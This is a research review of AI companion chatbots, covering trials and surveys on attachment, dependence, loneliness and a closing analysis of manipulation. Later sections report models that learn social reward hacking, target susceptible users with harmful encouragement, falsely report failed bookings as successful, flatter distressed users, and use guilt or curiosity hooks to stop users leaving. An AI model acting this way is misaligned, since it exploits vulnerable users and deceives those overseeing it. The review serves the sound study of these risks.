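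### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually rise and fall together, but not always, and someone may keep playing a slot machine long after it stops being fun. Wanting something more while enjoying it less may therefore be an early sign of dependence.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot can produce this separation. Kirk also led the earlier paper on socioaffective alignment. The study ran two trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults. In one, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

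The chatbots differed in how strongly they encouraged a social bond. Relationship-seeking models joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences, talked about themselves and expressed personal interest in the user, while relationship-avoiding models were cold and formal.

Kirk and colleagues controlled the model's warmth precisely with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They prepared about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a distant one, then adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. They set how warm or distant the model was by multiplying the vector by a number from −1 to +1, and at zero the model behaved as usual. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. When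 simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Within each trial, researchers randomly assigned people to one of five doses and to conversations about either personal matters, such as health and relationships, or UK government policy. Half had a chatbot that could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations.

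### Fading appeal and growing sadness

After every conversation, people rated how engaging the chatbot was. Every Friday, they rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. The table compares relationship-seeking models with relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

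| Measure | Average difference, in points | How the difference changed |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | Stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the end |

People in this trial gradually tired of the relationship-seeking models and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. Some loss of excitement is normal in human friendships too, but friends usually understand each other better over time. The participants felt less understood each week, whichever model they used, yet became sadder about stopping.

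Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been a reaction to the approaching end more than an attachment that had grown all month. Everyone faced the same ending, so this can't explain why sadness grew faster with relationship-seeking models. But that difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that did not rely on people's reports of their feelings. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time. In the four-week trial, 44% of participants said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice those among people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Moderately relationship-seeking models received the most goodbyes, but the coldest models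 also received many, so relationship-seeking models as a group did not receive significantly more than relationship-avoiding ones. Some participants probably said goodbye only out of politeness.

Finally, Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell. For 23% of them, liking fell while sadness rose, which the paper describes as a signal of dependency formation. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When people also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the figure was one in every 11. "Dependency" is a strong word, because the main classification counted only the direction of each change, so it included people whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly by week four.

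### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine displays too much emotion or claims to have had human experiences. Removing only the most extreme behaviour might therefore make a chatbot more likely to create attachment.

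Ordinary chatbots were already moving towards this peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking and found that it had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28. Training on people's immediate preferences may have contributed to the rise, because relationship-seeking models have their greatest advantage in the first conversation.

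The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. In a separate test, the sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a range slightly wider than the one used in the trials. People who talked to a warmer model were therefore probably also talking to one that agreed with them more, so the trial can't show how much of their attachment came from warmth and how much from sycophancy.

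### No gain in wellbeing, and little effect of memory

Participants completed questionnaires on wellbeing, depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks, and Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking models made no detectable difference to either score, and the plausible ranges exclude effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. This result is much more precise than that of the small Replika trial described earlier. People's moods improved slightly more after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but the advantage shrank over the month.

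Discussing personal matters unexpectedly left people with slightly lower emotional health than discussing policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in the single-conversation trial, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same, so personal conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm. The comparison between trials is less reliable because researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

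The lack of harm is only partly reassuring. Participants could spend at most 50 minutes a week with the chatbot, so the trial could not detect uncontrolled use or use that replaces time with friends. It also studied the general population under close supervision, so its average results are weak evidence about rare, severe cases.

Giving the chatbot access to past conversations had no detectable effect on how engaging people found it or on their psychosocial health, and little effect on attachment. People did notice the difference, rating its apparent memory of past conversations at 84 out of 100 when it had access and 33 when it did not. Memory shifted their view of the chatbot from tool toward friend by about three points, compared with about 14 points for relationship-seeking. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model were more likely to think that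 it remembered them, which suggests that a warm manner can create some of the impression of being known.

### Following users for a year

Companion users have often been talking to chatbots for much longer than four weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

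Use tended to persist. Other things equal, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive than average at the start were 0.43 standard deviations above average in intensity a year later. They also later used chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves, even after accounting for whether they had originally come for companionship. A habit that starts as entertainment may therefore become more personal.

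Persistent use counts as dependence only if it also lacks benefit or causes some harm. Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing with questions from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. The link was indirect, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing at that time. This indirect link was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

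Heavier users at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this mainly explains their lower wellbeing, but the figures give only weak support for that. For intensity of use, reduced in-person contact accounts for a difference in wellbeing of −0.02, and −0.06 remains. The remaining −0.06 could be due to chance or to a cause that the survey missed. The researchers asked about in-person time only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen for anyone.

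The same Stanford research group published a study of what people disclose to AI companions in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that the study covered 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated their chats. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but slightly more than half described a chatbot as something like a friend or partner. Users sought emotional or social support in more than 80% of the donated sessions. A developer who relied on users' stated purposes would therefore miss many of the people forming a bond with a chatbot.

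In one survey, people who were more willing to share sensitive information with a chatbot had lower wellbeing, whereas people who confide in other people usually have higher wellbeing. Intensive chatbot use also went with lower wellbeing among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether the chatbot use or the low wellbeing came first. People who are already distressed have more to confide, and those without friends have fewer alternatives to a chatbot.

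Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, offer better evidence about whether loneliness precedes chatbot use or follows it. They surveyed adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. When people felt more emotionally isolated than before, they tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. When their social use of chatbots rose, they tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. One would expect this circular pattern if loneliness led people to use chatbots and that use made them lonelier.

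Whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who used chatbots more later felt more isolated. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict a loss of connection. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a sense of connection changes slowly, while feelings of isolation vary more. That is plausible, but chance also affects the results of a single question more easily. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

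Researchers can use public posts to study what people wrote before they joined a companion community. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2025) identified 3,451 Replika users on Reddit and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. Afterwards, they wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, relative to similar people who did not use companions. They also wrote more about other people and expressed more grief. The first forum post is an imprecise starting point, because someone may use Replika for months before mentioning it in a forum. Replika also made a change in February 2023 that upset many users, so some of the grief in these posts may have been about the app itself.

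### What self-selection and drop-out do to these results

The people in these surveys chose for themselves whether to use a companion. Lonely people are more likely to choose one, and an event such as a break-up could increase both their loneliness and their use. Folk and Dunn found that major life events did not predict a later increase in chatbot use, which counts against the explanation that such events cause both. But their list of events could not cover everything, such as a gradual falling-out with a friend.

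People who leave a study can distort its results further. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, mostly because those people had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Participants who used chatbots more intensively or had higher wellbeing at the start were less likely to return. Happy heavy users were therefore especially likely to be missing, which could make heavy use look worse for people than it is. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for use and wellbeing at the start, but no adjustment can recover what happened later to people who left, some of whom may have lost interest in the surveys after their wellbeing improved.

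Drop-out was also high in the study by Folk and Dunn, where only 979 of 2,149 participants completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who began the conversations reached the end, and drop-out was similar in every group. That trial is good evidence of cause over a month, while the surveys show correlations over a year. Combining these strengths would require a year-long randomised trial, in which researchers would have to persuade some people to give up a companion or others to start using one.

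### Routes to dependence

The relationship-seeking trial showed that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment. Researchers have proposed several other ways in which dependence might develop, with less evidence:

| Route | How it would work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | The person turns to the agent whenever they feel bad and gets less practice at coping in other ways | Inferred |
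| Reassurance | Each answer relieves a worry for a while, so the person learns to ask again | Inferred |
| Displaced contact | Time with the agent replaces time with other people | Linked in surveys, not shown to be a cause |
| Memory | Leaving means giving up an agent that knows the person | Inferred, with little effect of memory over four weeks |

Constant availability attracts people. In *"She's Like a Person but Better"* (2025), users of Replika and ChatGPT valued chatbots for always being there and never losing patience. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that these relationships also lack a natural endpoint. Therapy ends and friends move away, but an app can continue indefinitely. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test. One test would be to make a companion unavailable at night for a random half of its users and see whether they sleep better, phone a friend or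 open another app.

The idea that reassurance can prolong worry comes from the treatment of anxiety. Someone who fears they have offended a colleague may ask a companion every evening whether their email sounded rude. The answer calms them, but they never find out that they could have tolerated the doubt. Kirk and colleagues' results fit this account. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from seven points to ten over the month. But the trial did not measure reassurance-seeking, and a debate about taxation gives people less reason to want the chatbot between sessions. Usage logs would not settle the question either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar use can be casual enjoyment or a person's main way of managing distress.

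The survey by Zhang and colleagues found an association consistent with chatbots displacing human contact, but trIal evidence so far does not support displacement. Fang and colleagues found no difference in how much people socialised between the versions of ChatGPT they tested, although their trial had no group without a chatbot. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, researchers randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Displacement would therefore matter if chatbots replaced time with fellow students, but it may do no harm if they replaced time spent alone.

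Memory is the route to dependence most specific to needs-based agents, because their usefulness depends on what they have learned about a person. Someone who has spent three years correcting an agent's picture of them would have to start again with a competitor. The four-week trial doesn't rule this out, since participants had little history to lose after twenty short conversations. It also measured how people felt about a chatbot with memory, not whether they would refuse to leave it. Researchers could test that by offering long-term users a better agent, with or without a copy of their history, and counting how many switch.

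### When a companion changes

An agent's maker can change the agent's personality overnight or shut it down. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an early study of Replika, found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. These users also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about.

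Two real changes have since shown what such losses look like. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had announced beforehand and which many users found colder. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes how De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change:

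| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Announced in advance |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Increase | 25 points | 13 points |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both said that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Many of the negative posts may have come from customers annoyed at losing a feature, but posts expressing sadness and anger about loss also increased. People who post in these forums are also probably more devoted than most users, and the language in a post is not enough to diagnose anyone.

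The smaller increase for ChatGPT might suggest that a warning helps, which would fit the research on warnings that Wang and colleagues cite. The Reddit comparison cannot confirm this, because the two cases differed in much more than whether users were warned. Replika's users had chosen an app for intimate relationships, and some experienced the change as a romantic rejection. Most people use ChatGPT for other things, and its update changed the tone of conversations without removing a whole kind of relationship.

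A warning could also bring some of the sadness forward. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress rose most in the final week, when people knew the separation was coming. But advance notice also gives people time to save conversations, say goodbye or find other company. Among participants who chose to say goodbye, 2% to 3.5% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 16% for the coldest model. A company could test whether notice reduces grief by warning a random selection of users two weeks before an update and the rest on the day. Such tests may become more urgent, since *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) predicts that new rules protecting vulnerable users will cause more companions to change or close. It also finds that no platform has deliberately designed how these relationships end.

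### The dispute over attachment and addiction

Many researchers doubt that "attachment" and "addiction" are the right words for people's bonds with robots and chatbots. A critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the review accepts that the bonds can be personally meaningful, but concludes that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and that people's involvement varies widely.

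In John Bowlby's attachment theory, which he developed from the bond between infants and their carers, an attachment figure is someone a person stays close to, turns to when frightened and relies on as a secure base from which to explore. The person is also distressed when that figure is absent. Sadness at the end of a chatbot study fits only part of this description, and people also feel sad when a television series ends.

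One argument against the term "addiction" concerns measurement. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object that researchers have built scales for ChatGPT addiction by adapting criteria for substance use. Thinking about a drug all day indicates a problem, but someone may think about ChatGPT all day because they use it at work. Such scales can classify enthusiasm as illness. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis, although many studies treat it as a behavioural addiction.

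Other researchers think the comparison with addiction is justified. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied the symptoms users report and distinguished escapist role-play, companionship and compulsive searching for knowledge as types of addiction. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the grief and anger after Replika's change to withdrawal, but accepts that this may not be clinically diagnosable. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose a behavioural addiction framework because they worry that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people, in rare cases with psychotic symptoms.

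The sceptics have the stronger argument about terminology. Withdrawal and grief can look alike, and people grieve for many things to which they are not addicted. Kirk and colleagues also note that, unlike with drugs, the highest dose of relationship-seeking put people off. They think displacement, in which an activity of little benefit takes time from better ones, may describe their results better than addiction does. But the 12 studies' failure to establish an addiction does not rule out harm. Severe cases are hard to study, partly because conversations are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is using court documents and simulated users to look for early warning signs.

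Designers can act on what is known without a diagnosis, but they need to distinguish dependence from ordinary reliance. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* uses "dependence" only for impaired control or harm to daily life, regardless of how often someone uses a chatbot or how much it means to them. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes distinguishing a meaningful bond from a persistent inability to adapt when that bond changes. It presents this as a hypothesis, to be accepted only if the inability to adapt predicts distress better than a person's general reliance on AI does.

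Some reliance is both chosen and useful. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. Some companion users interviewed by Yuan and colleagues described gaining social confidence, though others described withdrawing from people. Dunn has also found that chatbots can encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and half of them prepared for it with an AI. Those who used the AI were more likely to have the conversation.

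## How support can become manipulation

To help a lonely person, a needs-based agent has to infer that they are lonely. The same inference can indicate which messages the person will find hard to resist. If developers train the agent on approval or engagement, it can learn to exploit the person's vulnerability without anyone intending it. The evidence comes from companion apps, general chatbots and models trained on simulated users. Nobody has yet tested this in a complete needs-based agent.

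### Rewards that depend on feelings

In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not want. In a standard example, a robot that earns points for cleaning up learns to knock over vases so that it has more mess to clean. Kirk and colleagues warn of social reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward by changing what a person wants or perceives. The reward could be a longer conversation, a higher rating or more disclosure of personal information.

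Suppose a developer rewards a companion for how understood its users say they feel. The companion can raise that score in several ways:

- It can understand people better, for example by asking about things it has missed.
- It can produce the feeling without the understanding, by agreeing with whatever they say.
- It can change their standards, so that they come to think that being understood means never being contradicted.

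The developer sees the same rise in each case. Agreement is probably the easiest to learn, because it requires little knowledge of the person.

Researchers already train models on rewards based on how users feel. *EIBench* (2026) describes a reward that combines two scores, one for how upset a simulated user is and one for how willing they are to trust and engage with the model. Both scores could improve equally whether the user calmed down because the model helped them find a way through an argument with their sister or because it told them the argument was all her fault.

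Changes in people's standards are harder to detect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", a gradual process in which a system's own objectives become its users' preferences, so that it seems to be serving their wishes. After only five days with the relationship adviser tested by Akbulut and colleagues, people found it more acceptable to tell an AI intimate things (by 0.74 points) and to seek friendship from one (by 0.47 points). This change need not be harmful, and the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison. But when a company asks users whether its chatbot behaves appropriately, their idea of appropriate behaviour may already have changed.

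### Training on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that training can produce manipulation. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

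In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it supported the idea. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users to act on these temptations. Williams and colleagues then made the test more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

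Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a susceptible user gives one point for encouragement and none for good advice, and everyone else does the opposite:

| What the chatbot does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.98 |
| Encourages susceptible users and gives the rest good advice | 1.00 |

The last policy scores slightly higher than the others, which can be enough for training to produce it. It is also hard to detect, because an inspector who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect only two with susceptible users and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

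The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. They also had another model remove problematic conversations before training. In a second setting, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

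When the therapy chatbot could write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who read it could easily mistake it for concern for the user.

The study's main weakness is that its simulated users were programmed to reward harm, so it can't show how many real people would do so. The pattern also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, and it appeared even when the model was not told outright that a user was gullible.

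### Whether the model can see who is susceptible

Later work suggests that the kind of harm depends on what the model knows about each user. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from none to half, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were to blame. Other Reddit users had judged half of these people to be at fault.

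Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Each increase of ten percentage points in the proportion of validation-seekers among training users raised that share by three to four points, while training without any such users left it unchanged. The model could still tell the two kinds of post apart as well as before, but it sided with both kinds of poster more often. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the effect. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked the model to say if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request.

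Zhang and colleagues got a very different result when they let the model see each user's goal during training. The model then sided with at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other at-fault posters less often than before training. This resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

A needs-based agent would be closer to the second case because it is built to work out what each user wants. With a better estimate of each user's state, it could flatter most users less but the most susceptible users more. Average scores might then improve even as the harm became more concentrated among those susceptible users.

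Some commercial models also become more agreeable when a user is distressed. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) gave six models the same facts about a premature decision, with and without expressions of distress. One AI judge's average score for how strongly the models endorsed the decision rose from 27.9 to 41.8 when the user was distressed. The increase was about 25 points for Gemini Pro, but Claude Opus showed no significant change. The test can't show what caused these differences, but it shows that a model can respond to a distressed person without becoming more agreeable.

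### When users say goodbye

In design, a dark pattern is an interface feature that works against its users. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to chatbot replies, including those that steer people into longer or unintended conversations. The best-studied example is how chatbots reply when someone tries to leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the companion's final reply as manipulative if, for example, it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss or implied that leaving would hurt the companion.

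| App | Manipulative replies | Shows adverts | Sells premium features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average was 37.4% excluding Flourish, the wellbeing app from the student trial described earlier. The audit can't show whether companies wrote these replies into their products, whether the models learned them in training, or whether some of the characters were playing possessive lovers. The last explanation is plausible for apps such as PolyBuzz and Character.ai, which offer many different invented characters.

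De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether the replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and choose a farewell message, and randomly varied the companion's reply. When the companion simply said goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When it said it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer.

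Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages that people sent after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to go, and in 43% they replied politely, as if to avoid giving offence. The delay was only a minute or two, and these were paid participants who had only just started talking to the chatbot, but a companion chatbot could use the same tactic every night.

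A further experiment tested whether such tactics would drive customers away. People read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. A reply in which the companion role-played grabbing the user's arm scored 74, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The "one more thing" message scored 43, although people recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that tracked only cancellations would therefore drop the crudest tactics but keep the "one more thing" message, which was the most effective.

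### Advice that always agrees

Sycophancy can keep people coming back to an AI even when the AI doesn't ask them to stay. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. An earlier version of the paper (2025) describes two of these. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows how the sycophantic AI changed people's ratings on seven-point scales, compared with a non-sycophantic one.

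| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses about 9% higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. One possible reason for the effect on relationships is that the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

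These are large effects for one conversation, but the comparison overstates the effect of agreement alone. In the imagined conflicts, the other AI said the person was wrong, so the difference combines the effects of agreement and criticism. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides.

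People using the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They spent as much time with others, so the AI seems to have changed how they felt about their relationships more than how much they socialised. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The narrower gap was associated with lower satisfaction.

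This is the best evidence so far that an AI can change the standard by which people judge a conversation. But the effect was small, the measure was exploratory, and the researchers chose topics on which agreement could be unwise. The group without AI did not complete the weekly surveys that covered social satisfaction, so the trial can't show whether sycophantic AI made people less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot. The trial also found no difference in mood-related wellbeing between the three versions. Similarly, the relationship-seeking trial found no effect on emotional health.

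Letting users choose may not solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### What happens in ordinary use

Experiments can't show how often such problems occur outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's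 values, the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user.

A Claude model classified the conversations. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a person's view of reality, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude agreed with people who believed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software.

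Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

The potential for disempowerment rose with the person's vulnerability. This is only weak evidence that the model had learned to target vulnerable people, because distressed people may ask for more reassurance. In the conversations that distorted users' view of reality, the users themselves often sought confirmation and built on it. *Position* describes press reports of a similar process, in which frightened users took an assistant's ordinary supportive language as evidence that their fears were true.

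In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. The users who rewarded harmful replies in the study by Williams and colleagues were invented, but this finding suggests that some real users reward them too. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and some may have good reasons for wanting to be told what to do. Even so, a developer who trained on these ratings without correction would reward some of the conversations that most needed attention.

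### How much a personal profile adds

The evidence is mixed on whether a system is more persuasive when it knows more about a person. Akbulut and colleagues summarise two studies that reached different conclusions. Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages about products, politics and health to people's personality or political views. People found the matched messages more persuasive than generic ones, and the matched messages had more effect on outcomes such as how much people were willing to pay or donate. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tailored political arguments to people's demographic details or existing opinions, and found that this had only a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and the rhetorical strategy.

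Both findings could be right, because matching a message to a person can make it more persuasive than a generic one and still help less than improving the argument. The studies also used different information about people and measured different outcomes, so they don't give a single figure for how much a profile adds to persuasion.

Neither study tested the kind of knowledge a needs-based agent would have, such as months of personal history and an estimate of the person's current mood. The farewell experiments suggest that timing may matter more than a detailed profile. The most effective message was the same for everyone, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The companion only had to know that the person was leaving. An agent that could also tell when someone was lonely might time its messages more effectively, but this is untested.

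### One message at midnight

Any supportive message influences the person, so influence alone does not make a message manipulative. Four criteria can help distinguish support from manipulation: whether the influence is open, whether the person would endorse it, whether they can reverse its effects, and whose interest it serves.

Suppose Daniel lives alone and has told his AI companion that he wants to be asleep by 11:30 and to see more of his family. At midnight he writes that he is going to bed. The agent estimates that he is lonely and replies, "Wait, I've been wondering about your brother all day."

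**Openness.** One test is whether the message would still work if Daniel knew why the agent had sent it. The agent mentioned his brother because Daniel finds that subject hard to leave, not because it had been wondering about anything. If it told him so, the message would probably lose much of its appeal. But openness is not enough, because people can recognise a trick and still fall for it. A shopper may know that a countdown clock is a sales tactic and hurry anyway.

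**Endorsement.** Daniel's bedtime goal suggests that he would not approve. He might say the next morning that he was glad to have talked, but people in the sycophancy experiments also approved of the AI that distorted their judgement. His answer would be more informative if he were away from the agent and knew how it chose the message. Kirk and colleagues similarly want systems to help users notice patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse on reflection.

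**Reversibility** measures how much is at stake. Daniel can make up for one late night, but he would find it harder to reverse a hundred of them, or a growing sense that his brother is less interesting to talk to than the app. Reversibility can't identify manipulation, though, because honest advice to sell a house may have permanent effects and a guilt trip may take only a minute of someone's time.

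**Interest.** The company benefits if Daniel stays, and he may benefit too, because he is lonely. Such mixed interests are normal; therapists, for example, charge for their time. It helps to ask whether the agent would send the same message if the company gained nothing. But a message that serves Daniel's interests can still be dishonest. If the agent faked curiosity to stop him going out to drink, it would still bypass his judgement.

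If manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement and that they would reject if they understood it, openness and endorsement are the main tests for it. Reversibility and interest help show how serious a case is and where to look for other cases.

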